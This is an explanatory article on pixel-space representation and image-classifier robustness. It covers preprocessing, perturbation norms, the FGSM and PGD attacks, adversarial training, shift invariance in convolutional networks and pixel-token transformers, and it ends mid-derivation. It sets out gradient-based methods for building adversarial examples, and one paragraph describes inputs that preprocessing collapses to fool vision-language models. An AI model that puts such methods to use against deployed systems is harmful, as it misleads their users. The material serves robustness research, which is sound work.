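# Pixel-space representation of images and its effect on classifier robustness

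## Images as lists of pixel values

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "cat" or "truck". Its input is a list of numbers, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point in the picture. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute their answers through many steps of simple arithmetic. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, which engineers set by training the network on labelled examples. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary photographs, but a deliberately chosen change to the input can switch the answer even when the change is too slight for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) called these altered pictures "adversarial examples", and they made one from every picture they tried, on every network they studied.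 A classifier is robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right answer under such changes.

Researchers disagree about how much of this weakness comes from the way a picture becomes numbers, so the conversion is the place to begin.

### From stored file to input

Most photographs reach a classifier as JPEG files, which store compressed data for rebuilding the pixel values rather than the values themselves. For each small block of the picture, the file records the strengths of a set of wave patterns, with separate entries for brightness and colour. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes the decoding steps. The software reads the bytes, unpacks variable-length codes, puts the wave strengths back in order, scales them to roughly their original size, adds the waves together (the inverse discrete cosine transform) and converts the result to red, green and blue.

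Two programs can carry out these steps and get different pictures. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that the JPEG standard does not require decoders to agree bit for bit. Some software libraries also use a faster but less precise version of the wave-adding step.

The software next resizes the image, because a classifier usually works at one fixed size. The *resnet50* page in the documentation for PyTorch, a popular programming library, gives the usual steps for ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs). The software shrinks the image until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cuts out the central 224 by 224 square. Each new pixel is typically a weighted average of several old ones, so detail is lost. For example, if the resizer averages neighbouring pairs, raising the left pixel of a pair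 by 10 and lowering the right one by 10 does not change the output.

In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of visibly different pictures that become bit-identical inputs after resizing, even though the same question has opposite correct answers for the two pictures. Of the 20 preprocessing set-ups they screened, 17 allowed such pairs. They targeted vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in text, but any classifier that shrinks its input by averaging loses detail in the same way.

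*SysNoise* (2023) measured how much these accidental differences matter when engineers train a network with one piece of software and run it with another. A ResNet-50 with 76.4% accuracy on ImageNet lost about 1 percentage point when the decoder changed. Changing the resizing method lowered its accuracy by 0.75 points on average and 1.69 at worst. Small networks lost more, and a tiny one meant for microcontrollers lost 9.3 points under the worst resizing method. Slightly different pixels can therefore reduce a classifier's accuracy even without an attack, though the loss is modest for a network of ordinary size.

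After decoding and resizing, each intensity is a whole number from 0 to 255, the range of eight bits. A colour pixel has three intensities, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). The software then divides each intensity by 255, so that 0 is fully dark and 1 is fully bright. PyTorch's *ToTensor* function, now deprecated in favour of an equivalent pair of steps, does this division and also groups the numbers by channel. The smallest step on the new scale is 1/255, or about 0.004. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an 8-bit picture discards differences in intensity smaller than this step, and concluded that a sensible classifier should not react to them.

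Many networks also need normalisation, in which the software subtracts an average from each channel's values and divides the result by a typical spread (0.485 and 0.229 for red in the ResNet-50 recipe). This changes only the units, but readers can misjudge the size of a change if they don't know which units it is in. For example, a change of 8/255 to a red value is 0.031 before normalisation and 0.137 after it. The best-known picture in the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues has changes of 0.007, which is one 8-bit step after their network's own conversion. All sizes below are on the scale from 0 to 1.

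The last step is flattening, which turns the grid of values into one long list, or vector. The files of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten categories, already store each picture this way. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the layout as 1,024 red values, row by row from the top, followed by 1,024 green values and 1,024 blue values. Each row has 32 pixels, so moving down one pixel in the picture means moving 32 places along the list. A pixel's green value is 1,024 places after its red one. Convolutional networks keep the grid instead of flattening it at the start, but the number of values is the same.

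The input dimension, d, is the number of values in an image, which equals its height times its width times its number of colour channels. For a 32×32 colour image d is 3,072, and for a 224×224 one it is 150,528. Pixel space is the set of all possible images of one size, each a point whose d coordinates are its intensities. With 256 levels per value, the pixel space of 32×32 colour images contains 256 to the power 3,072 images, a number about 7,400 digits long.

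### Measuring an attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The attacker starts from a picture x that the classifier gets right and looks for a change δ, with one number for each pixel value in x, such that the classifier gets x + δ wrong. If δ could be any size, the attacker could replace the picture with a photograph of something else, so researchers count only changes whose size is within a fixed perturbation budget, ε (epsilon).

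*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) lists three widely used measures of the size of a change, two of which dominate the literature on images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The mean squared error (MSE) is the squared L2 norm divided by d, or the average squared change per value.

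$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2} \qquad \mathrm{MSE}=\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{d}$$

The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity, which lets the attacker move every value at once by up to eight 8-bit steps. If all d values move by the full 8/255, the L2 norm of the change is √(d × (8/255)²), or (8/255) × √d. This is 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74, at 32×32, and 0.0314 × 388, or about 12.2, at 224×224. The MSE is about 0.00098 in both cases. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, give the general rule that, for the same change per value, the Lp norm grows as d to the power 1/p.

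The conversion matters when comparing robustness across image sizes. An L2 budget of 1.74 is enough to change every value of a 32×32 image by eight steps, but every value of a 224×224 image by only a little more than one.

How does an attacker find a damaging δ? Every network trains against a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct category a low score. The input gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as each input value changes, so it consists of d separate rates. Goodfellow and colleagues turned it into an attack that takes a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

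$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

Each pixel value goes up by ε if that raises the loss and down by ε otherwise. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to a first approximation, the loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute rates at which it changes with each pixel value. These small changes all raise the loss, whereas the effects of random changes would mostly cancel out.

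In the first experiments, Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Pixel changes chosen to cause errors, with a root-MSE of 0.058, reduced the network's accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise nearly twice as strong caused no errors.

A stronger attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small gradient steps and, after each one, moves any value outside the budget back within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how thoroughly PGD searches by starting it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended at different points but with very similar losses. The researchers inferred that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but granted that isolated points with much higher loss might exist.

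Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Any error in a measured value makes it too high, because a better attack may be found later. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. Changing the JPEG decoder lowers accuracy by about one percentage point, though that figure comes from different images and a different network. This rough comparison suggests that most of the harm comes from how the pixel changes are chosen.

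Measured robustness depends on the attack used, so a defence can look effective just because it makes that attack fail. Some defences hide or scramble the input gradient, which defeats attacks that follow gradients even though changes that fool the classifier still exist. Testers can address this with an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues cite 2018 work by Athalye and others, who replaced the hidden gradients with approximations and defeated all the leading defences of this kind.

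Adversarial training takes a more direct route: engineers train the network on images that they perturb, at each step, to raise its current loss. Mądry and colleagues wrote the aim as one formula, given here for an L-infinity budget:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, y for the correct label of picture x, and E for the average over labelled pictures. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is the training, which adjusts the parameters to keep the loss low even under that worst-case change. In practice, each batch of pictures undergoes a new PGD attack, and the network then gets an ordinary training update on the altered pictures. In 2017, a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept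 46% accuracy against PGD.

Random noise cannot replace the inner maximum in adversarial training. In an earlier MNIST experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, training on adversarial examples cut a network's error under the fast gradient sign attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random pixel changes of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2% in one version and 90.4% in another.

The protection also applies only to changes inside the budget. *SysNoise* found that adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones under most kinds of software mismatch, including a switch of decoder or resizing method.

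### Why pixel distance is a poor measure of likeness

All these definitions use distance in pixel space as a stand-in for how different two pictures look, but this can fail badly. For example, if a 32×32 checkerboard of alternating black and white pixels is shifted sideways by one pixel, it looks the same to a viewer, but every black pixel becomes white and every white pixel becomes black. All 3,072 values change by 1, so the L2 distance between the two pictures is √3,072, or about 55, the greatest possible for pictures of that size.

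| Change | L-infinity | L2 at 32×32 | L2 at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value moves by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| One random-noise picture replaces another | close to 1 | about 22.6 | about 158 |
| One-pixel checkerboard shifts by one pixel | 1 | 55.4 | 388 |

The noise row follows from a formula in Salvatore and colleagues, who give the expected squared distance between two uniformly random images as d/6. In L2 distance, then, a checkerboard is farther from its shifted copy than one random image typically is from another. The norms also rank changes differently. At 32×32, taking a single value from fully dark to fully bright is a smaller change in L2 than shifting every value by 8/255, but about 32 times larger in L-infinity.

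Photographs are much smoother than checkerboards, so a one-pixel shift changes their pixel values less, but pixel distance still doesn't reliably match visual similarity. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that a shift or rotation people can hardly detect may produce a large distance, while two pictures from different categories may lie close together. Szegedy and colleagues made a related remark about pictures of one object from two viewpoints, which are far apart in pixel space but share a label.

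The distance formulas compare each pixel value only with the value at the same position in the other image, so which pixels are neighbours has no effect on the result. Applying the same random shuffle to the pixels of two photographs leaves every such distance between them unchanged, even though neither photograph is recognisable afterwards.

Learned distances do better, up to a point. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses one called LPIPS, which passes both pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses. Earlier work had found that such comparisons match human judgements well. But because LPIPS relies on a neural network, it is also vulnerable to small pixel changes. *R-LPIPS* (2023) changed each value by at most 0.05 and raised the LPIPS distance between the original and altered versions of nearly all its test pictures above 0.5. People are supposed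 to see a difference at that level, but the two versions still looked almost the same.

Researchers still use pixel norms because they are simple and because, at small budgets, images that are close in pixel values generally look alike, as when one is within 8/255 of the other. But images that look alike can be far apart in pixel values, so a classifier with high robust accuracy may still fail on a small rotation. Mądry and colleagues, who used the L-infinity budget throughout, called better measures of similarity an important direction for future research.

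### The disputed cause

It is unclear which part of this arrangement makes small changes so effective. The answer would help an engineer decide whether to alter the size of the picture, the network, the encoding or the training. After more than a decade of proposals, Salvatore and colleagues still call the geometric reasons for the problem "mysterious". Five candidate explanations place the cause in different parts of the arrangement.

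- The number of pixels is to blame, because an attacker who can nudge thousands of values at once can add up many negligible changes into a large one.
- The emptiness of pixel space is to blame, because real images fill only a thin region of it and training does little to settle what a classifier does elsewhere.
- Fine detail that people do not see is to blame, because some of it really does help to predict the label, and a classifier that relies on it will follow an attacker who alters it.
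- Convolution is to blame, because the operation that suits a network to the pixel grid also makes it sensitive to particular patterns of change.
- The encoding is to blame, because raw intensities carry every tiny change straight into the network, where JPEG compression, coarser intensity levels or learned codes might absorb it.

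## How convolutional networks use the pixel grid

Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers for most of the 2010s, build into their arithmetic the neighbour relation that pixel distances ignore.

### Convolution, pooling and stride

A neural network works in layers, each of which turns one set of numbers into another. In a fully connected (or dense) layer, every output is a weighted sum of every input, and training sets the weights. In a convolutional layer, each output is a weighted sum of a small patch of inputs, and the same weights apply at every position. For 3×3 patches of a colour picture, the output of filter k at row i and column j is

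$$y_k[i,j]=\sum_{c=1}^{3}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_k[u,v,c]\;x[i+u,\,j+v,\,c]$$

Here x[i, j, c] is the intensity at row i, column j and colour channel c, and the filter w_k is a set of 27 weights. A filter with weights of −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right gives a large output wherever the picture gets brighter from left to right. Each filter produces its own grid of outputs, called a feature map. Software usually surrounds the picture with zeros so that the feature map has the same height and width as the picture.

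Convolution builds in two assumptions about images. The first is locality, which means that each output depends only on nearby pixels. The second is weight sharing, which means that the same weights are used at every position, because a pattern worth detecting in one corner is assumed to be worth detecting everywhere.

Locality and weight sharing together greatly reduce the number of parameters. Suppose a layer turns a 32×32 colour image, with 3,072 values, into 64 feature maps of 32×32, with 65,536 values. A fully connected layer needs one weight for each pair of input and output, or 3,072 × 65,536 = 201,326,592 in total. Locality alone, with 27 weights per output, would reduce this to 1,769,472. With weight sharing as well, all 1,024 positions in a feature map use the same 27 weights, so the 64 filters need 64 × 27 = 1,728 weights.

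After each convolution, the network applies a non-linear function to every value, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Later layers apply new filters to the feature maps. After two 3×3 layers, each output depends on a 5×5 area of the picture, and after three layers, it depends on a 7×7 area.

Most networks also shrink their feature maps. A layer with a stride of two computes its output only at every second row and column, so a 32×32 map becomes 16×16. Pooling replaces each small window with one number, either its largest value (max pooling) or its mean (average pooling). Shrinking reduces computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. At the end, many networks use global pooling, which averages each feature map over all its positions, leaving one number per map for the final decision.

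### What happens when the picture moves

A layer is shift equivariant if its output moves with the image, and shift invariant if the output does not change at all. Let T_s stand for a shift by s pixels, so that (T_s x)[i] = x[i − s]. In one dimension, and ignoring the edges of the picture, the proof that convolution is equivariant takes two lines:

$$\begin{aligned}(w*T_s x)[i]&=\sum_u w[u]\,x[i+u-s]\\&=(w*x)[i-s]=(T_s(w*x))[i]\end{aligned}$$

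The ReLU acts on every position in the same way, so a stack of convolutions and ReLUs is equivariant too. Global pooling then turns equivariance into invariance, because a shifted feature map holds the same values in different places and has the same total:

$$\sum_i y[i-s]=\sum_i y[i]$$

*Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) stresses that a network with a stride of one throughout and global pooling at the end must give the same output for an image and its shifted copy, even if the image is nothing like the training data.

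A stride greater than one removes the guarantee of shift invariance. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) gives the example of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max pooling over pairs with a stride of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row shifts by one place, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. The totals are 2 and 4, so the outputs still differ after global average pooling.

Zhang's explanation is that max pooling with a stride of two amounts to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. The discarding does the damage. Let S be the total of a row before it, and let A be the total at the even positions minus the total at the odd ones. Then:

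$$\text{even total}=\frac{S+A}{2}\qquad\text{odd total}=\frac{S-A}{2}$$

A one-pixel shift swaps the even and odd positions, so the total of the kept pixels stays the same only if A is zero. A measures how strongly the row alternates from one pixel to the next. This alternation is the highest spatial frequency (the fastest variation in intensity) that a pixel grid can represent. Chaman and Dokmanić derive the same condition with Fourier transforms in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020).

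Engineers call this effect aliasing, where a pattern too fine for the new grid reappears as a false, coarser one. It also makes wheels seem to spin backwards in films. In an extreme case, keeping every second pixel in each direction turns a checkerboard of single pixels entirely black or entirely white, depending on where the sampling starts. The sampling theorem guarantees a faithful copy only if the grid takes at least two samples per cycle of the finest pattern, and ordinary convolutional networks do nothing to ensure this.

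The problem grows with depth because the strides of successive layers multiply. In InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network, they multiply to 60, so Azulay and Weiss expect exact invariance for only 1 in 3,600 possible shifts.

They also measured how often a network's top category changes in practice, using 1,000 random ImageNet pictures. In one test, they cropped a square from the original photograph, then shifted the crop by one pixel. The top category changed for 6% to 7% of pictures in three networks from the PyTorch library. In another test, they shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224×224 background and moved it by one pixel. The top category then changed for 18% to 20% of pictures in the same networks, and for 29% in a ResNet-50 from a different library. People could not see the difference between the two versions. Unlike an adversarial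 attack, the tests applied the same kind of small shift to every picture instead of searching for a harmful change.

Azulay and Weiss found that these networks had learned to ignore small shifts mainly in pictures that resemble the training set, even though training on randomly placed crops should have taught them to do so more generally. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terrier pictures are close-ups with the face in the middle of the frame. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the answer for the test pictures most similar to training pictures, but it changed the answer close to 30% of the time for the least similar, even in the cropping test. The architecture makes the failure possible, and how often it happens depends heavily on the training data.

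Newer and larger models have the same problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024) report in *Lost in Translation* that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the internal representation of about 40% of test images in models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 30%, because a representation can change without changing the predicted category.

### Repairing the loss of invariance

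The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur before discarding samples, since blurring removes the finest patterns. Zhang inserted a small blur between the dense maximum and the discarding step. In his example, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which have the same total. On ImageNet, the strongest of three blurs raised ResNet-50's consistency (how often two shifted copies of a picture get the same category) by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6 points. Accuracy on ordinary pictures also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, although blurring discards detail.

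Blurring only partly fixes the problem because the ReLU can bring it back. Azulay and Weiss show this with a row containing a single 1 and a copy of that row shifted by one place. After blurring and sampling, the rows become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0, which both total 8. If the next step keeps only values above 5, the totals become 0 and 6. In their black-background test of Zhang's blurred networks, a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time.

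Chaman and Dokmanić found a way to subsample that is exactly invariant to shifts. A stride of two can keep any of four grids of pixels, depending on whether it starts at an odd or even row and column. An ordinary layer always keeps the same grid. When the picture shifts, the same four subsampled pictures appear, but on different grids. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, computes all four and keeps the one with the largest L2 norm, so it selects the same subsampled picture after a shift. The ReLU doesn't break this invariance, because the selected values are identical apart from their position.

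The table gives the consistency of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, in their experiments. None of these networks had trained on shifted pictures. A wrap-around shift moves pixels that leave one edge to the opposite edge, while an ordinary shift discards them and fills the empty space with blank pixels.

| Subsampling method | CIFAR-10, wrap-around | CIFAR-10, ordinary | ImageNet, wrap-around |
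|---|---|---|---|
| Standard stride | 90.9% | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Strongest blur | 98.2% | 95.1% | 87.9% |
| Adaptive sampling | 100% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Adaptive sampling with strongest blur | 100% | 96.3% | 99.98% |

Adaptive sampling keeps its 100% under wrap-around shifts before any training, and also on upside-down pictures, where the blurred network falls to 89.2%. It raised ResNet-18's accuracy on unshifted ImageNet pictures from 64.9% to 67.1%. But when a real scene moves in front of a camera, new content enters at the edge instead of wrapping around, and the differences spread inwards through the layers. With ordinary shifts on CIFAR-10, adaptive sampling did no better than the strongest blur for this network. Shifman and Weiss found that realistic one-pixel shifts could still fool models built for wrap-around invariance 11% of the time. Their method brought the rate for leading models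 below 5%, but lowered accuracy by about 1%.

A network can also avoid stride altogether. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant with about the same accuracy as a version with stride. The computation is manageable at CIFAR-10's 32×32 pixels but grows quickly with image size. Some researchers argue that invariance itself makes a network easier to attack.

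### Fully connected networks and the choice of coordinates

A fully connected network has no built-in information about the pixel grid, so it would learn just as well if the pixels in every image were shuffled in the same way.

Suppose an engineer multiplies every picture x, in both the training and test sets, by one fixed orthogonal matrix R. This is a rotation (possibly with a reflection) of pixel space, which preserves all straight-line distances and angles. It does not turn the picture on its side. Each new value is in general a mixture of all the old pixel values, so the result looks like noise. If the first layer's weights were W for the original pictures, the weights WRᵀ give the same outputs for the rotated ones:

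$$(WR^\top)(Rx)=Wx$$

Training preserves this match. Let g be the rate at which the loss changes with each of the first layer's outputs. A gradient step of size η on the original picture subtracts η g xᵀ from W. On the rotated picture it subtracts η g (Rx)ᵀ, which equals η g xᵀRᵀ, so the two sets of weights still differ only by the factor Rᵀ. The later layers receive identical inputs and updates. The argument also requires W and WRᵀ to be equally likely starting points. This holds if the initial weights are drawn independently from one Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution centred on zero, because their joint distribution is the same in every direction.

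Averaged over random starting weights, the network therefore learns equally well from the original and rotated pictures. The wave strengths that JPEG computes, suitably scaled and before any rounding, are also a rotation of the pixel values, so training on them instead would give this kind of network no advantage. Its robustness to L2 attacks would not change either, because rotation preserves the length of every change. L-infinity budgets, however, depend on the choice of coordinates.

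Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, use this symmetry to prove that fully connected networks can need far more data than convolutional ones. In their artificial task, each input is a list of d random values from a Gaussian distribution, and the label depends on whether the sum of the squares is larger in the first half than in the second. For any learning method with the rotation symmetry, the number of examples needed to bring the error below a certain fixed level grows at least as fast as d². A two-layer convolutional network can reach any chosen error with a number of examples that does not depend on d.

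The d² comes from counting rotations. A method with this symmetry performs equally well on the task and on every rotated version of it, so the examples must in effect identify which version it is being trained on. Specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes d(d − 1)/2 numbers, while each label supplies at most one bit. Going from 32×32 to 224×224 images multiplies d by 49 and d² by about 2,400. The theorem gives only the growth rate, so it does not predict how many photographs a real network needs.

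The training method also matters. The proof covers plain stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum (which carries over part of the previous step), and with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. It does not cover Adam or AdaGrad, two popular methods that scale the step for each weight separately. With those methods, shuffling the inputs does not affect how well a fully connected network learns, but rotating them can, and Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap. In their second task, a row of d pixels contains two bright ones, and the network must decide whether they are adjacent or have one dark pixel between them. A method unaffected by shuffling needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of a quarter. With d = 3,072, that is more than 300 examples, whereas a convolutional network can learn the task perfectly from nine with 99% probability.

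These tasks suit convolution well because the networks in the proofs combine values over blocks of neighbouring positions, and the labels depend on such blocks or on small local patterns. Li and colleagues also tested networks on real CIFAR-10 pictures, labelled by whether the red channel had a larger L2 norm than the green one. Convolutional networks with 10 channels per hidden layer consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer. The gap is therefore not confined to random inputs, but recognising objects is a very different task.

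### Transformers with one token per pixel

Transformers provide the strongest evidence that a classifier can work without built-in locality. A transformer processes a set of vectors called tokens. Its main operation, self-attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens, with weights that depend on their contents. This operation doesn't use the distance between tokens, so the network adds a position embedding to each token, a list of numbers that identifies its position.

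An ordinary vision transformer cuts a 224×224 picture into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and turns each patch into one token. Patches reintroduce locality, since the 256 pixels in a patch always enter the network together. *An Image Is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches* (Nguyen, Assran and colleagues, 2024) removed this locality by making every pixel a token. The first layer turns a pixel's red, green and blue values into a vector of 192 to 1,024 numbers, depending on model size. The position embeddings start random and change during training, so the design doesn't specify which pixels are neighbours.

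Transformers that used single pixels as tokens did better than transformers of the same size that used 2×2 patches. On CIFAR-100, which has 32×32 pictures in 100 categories, the small model's accuracy rose from 83.7% to 86.4%. On ImageNet, with pictures shrunk to 28×28 to save computation, the largest model's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 76.9%. Pixel tokens also helped in recognising flower species (45.8% to 46.3%) and in estimating the depth of a scene, where the typical error fell from 0.80 to 0.72.

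Averaging neighbouring pixels when shrinking the images could still have given the models information about the grid, so Nguyen and colleagues tried copying single pixels instead. The pixel model's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.6%, while the patch model's fell from 75.7% to 70.5%. The experiment removed locality from the architecture, but the ImageNet training recipe also included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another, and a network could learn something about the grid from that.

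Nguyen and colleagues also tested how much patches contribute to an ordinary vision transformer on 224×224 ImageNet pictures. Removing the position embeddings lowered accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.2%. They then restored the embeddings and swapped pairs of pixels before dividing each picture into patches, using the same swaps for every picture. Accuracy was still 80.5% after 10,000 swaps, which moved about 40% of the pixels, but fell to 57.6% after 25,000, which moved nearly all of them.

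Such a shuffle would not affect the pixel transformer, because it can learn any assignment of positions. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shuffling hurts the patch model so badly because it also disrupts weight sharing. The patch model applies the same weights to every patch, but after a shuffle the pixels in each patch come from a different arrangement of places in the image. The pixel transformer still applies the same weights to every pixel. Its success is therefore evidence against the need for locality, but provides little evidence about whether a network needs weight sharing.

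This is compatible with the proofs by Li and colleagues. The pixel transformer is also unaffected by shuffling, so their d/10 bound should apply to it. But for a picture with a few thousand values, the bound is a few hundred examples, and CIFAR-100 has tens of thousands of pictures. Built-in locality can reduce the amount of data a model needs without being necessary when data is plentiful.

Although pixel tokens work well, patches became standard partly because researchers often held the number of tokens fixed. With 196 tokens, one token per pixel allows only a 14×14 image, and Nguyen and colleagues found that this was the worst choice. When they kept the image at 64×64 and let the number of tokens grow, smaller patches always helped. The other reason is that using patches reduces computation, which in self-attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

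Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, extended the comparison to full-size pictures. They used a transformer for up to 4,096 tokens and a Mamba-based model for more. Mamba processes tokens in sequence, and its computation grows in proportion to their number. The accuracies below are for ImageNet, and the last column gives the Mamba-based model's training time per pass through the data on one A100 processor.

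| Patch size | Transformer, 64×64 pictures | Mamba-based model, 224×224 pictures | Hours per pass at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 68.2% | 82.6% | 0.45 |
| 8×8 | 76.9% | 83.9% | 1.76 |
| 4×4 | 80.1% | 84.3% | 6.86 |
| 2×2 | 80.8% | 84.5% | 27.45 |
| 1×1 | 81.3% | 84.6% | 115.08 |

Accuracy improves at every step, but at 224×224 the last step adds 0.1 points and takes about four times the computation. A transformer would need an estimated 968 hours per pass at that size. The 84.6% result is weaker evidence about locality than the transformer's 81.3%, because the order in which a sequential model processes pixels already reflects some neighbour relations.

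Wang and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the extra tokens rather than the finer detail. They kept the 16×16 patches and interpolated between the existing tokens to increase their number from 196 to 12,544. This raised accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 when the patches shrank to 2×2. They concluded that large patches discard fine detail that helps recognise objects.

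## The view that a large number of pixels makes classifiers fragile

Extra pixels can help a classifier recognise objects, but they also give an attacker more values to change. There are two arguments that this makes classifiers fragile on large images. The first is that a network combines its inputs in a way that lets thousands of tiny changes add up. The second is that pixel space has thousands of dimensions, so nearly every point in a region can lie close to the region's edge, whichever classifier is used.

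### One neuron with many inputs

The argument about the classifier is easiest to follow for a single neuron. It multiplies each of the d pixel values by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose every weight is either +1/√d or −1/√d. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε. Each change moves the total up by ε/√d, and there are d of them:

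$$\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^{d}|w_i|=d\times\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt d}=\varepsilon\sqrt d$$

If the signs of the changes are random, the variance of their sum over d pixels is d × ε²/d = ε², so the typical shift is only about ε regardless of the number of pixels.

With ε = 8/255, random signs shift the total by about 0.03 at any image size. The attacker shifts it by 1.74 at 32×32 and by 12.2, seven times as much, at 224×224. If the signs of the weights are random, the total for an unaltered image is typically about the root-mean-square pixel value, which cannot exceed 1. The attack is therefore large enough to change most answers even at 32×32.

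Weights of size 1/√d are realistic because engineers set a network's starting weights so that its outputs stay on the same scale however many inputs each neuron has. Goodfellow and colleagues made the linear argument in 2014 and predicted that an attacker's effect would grow in proportion to d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected the rate to √d because the earlier calculation did not account for weights shrinking as the number of inputs grows.

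Trained networks also withstand random changes much better than adversarial ones. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 categories apart and found a successful attack for about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images, with L2 norms up to five times that of the smallest successful attack. Typically, only 2.6% of the images were misclassified at least once. When the random changes could be up to ten times as large as the attack, the figure was 41% on CIFAR-10 but only 2.5% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

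Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary between two categories, the chance that a random change crosses the boundary falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. The lower figure for ImageNet fits this, although the networks and tasks also differed. The real boundaries probably curve, however, because a flat boundary cannot explain the 41%. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change ten times as long as the attack typically moves the image in the attack's direction by only about 0.18 times the attack's length, so it should almost never reach a flat boundary.

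The linear example doesn't prove that more pixels always make a classifier weaker, because robustness also depends on how strongly the neuron responds to real pictures. Suppose the neuron must tell bright pictures, with an average pixel value of 0.7, from dark ones, with an average of 0.3, and every weight is +1/√d. The totals are 0.7√d and 0.3√d, so a sensible threshold is 0.5√d. The attacker must shift the total by 0.2√d, which takes an ε of 0.2 at any image size. The gap between the two totals and the shift an attack can cause both grow in proportion to √d. Larger images weaken a classifier only if the gap grows more slowly than the shift, as it does with random weights.

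### From one neuron to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues extended the linear result to deep networks in four steps.

They begin with the loss. For a small change δ, the loss rises by approximately the input gradient multiplied by δ, entry by entry, and added up. The largest rise that an attacker can cause within an Lp budget is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon_p}\nabla_xL\cdot\delta=\varepsilon_p\,\|\nabla_xL\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1$$

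The Lq norm on the right is the dual of the Lp norm. For an L-infinity attack, q is 1, so the norm is the sum of absolute rates used to derive the fast gradient sign method. For an L2 attack, q is 2, and the best change is in the direction of the gradient.

The next step keeps the change per pixel value constant across image sizes, so ε_p = ε_∞ × d^(1/p). If a typical entry of the input gradient has size g, the Lq norm of the whole gradient is about g × d^(1/q). The exponents 1/p and 1/q add up to 1, so

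$$\varepsilon_p\,\|\nabla_xL\|_q\approx\varepsilon_\infty\,d^{1/p}\,d^{1/q}\,g=\varepsilon_\infty\,d\,g$$

The choice of norm has dropped out. For the damage to stay constant as images grow, g must shrink in proportion to 1/d.

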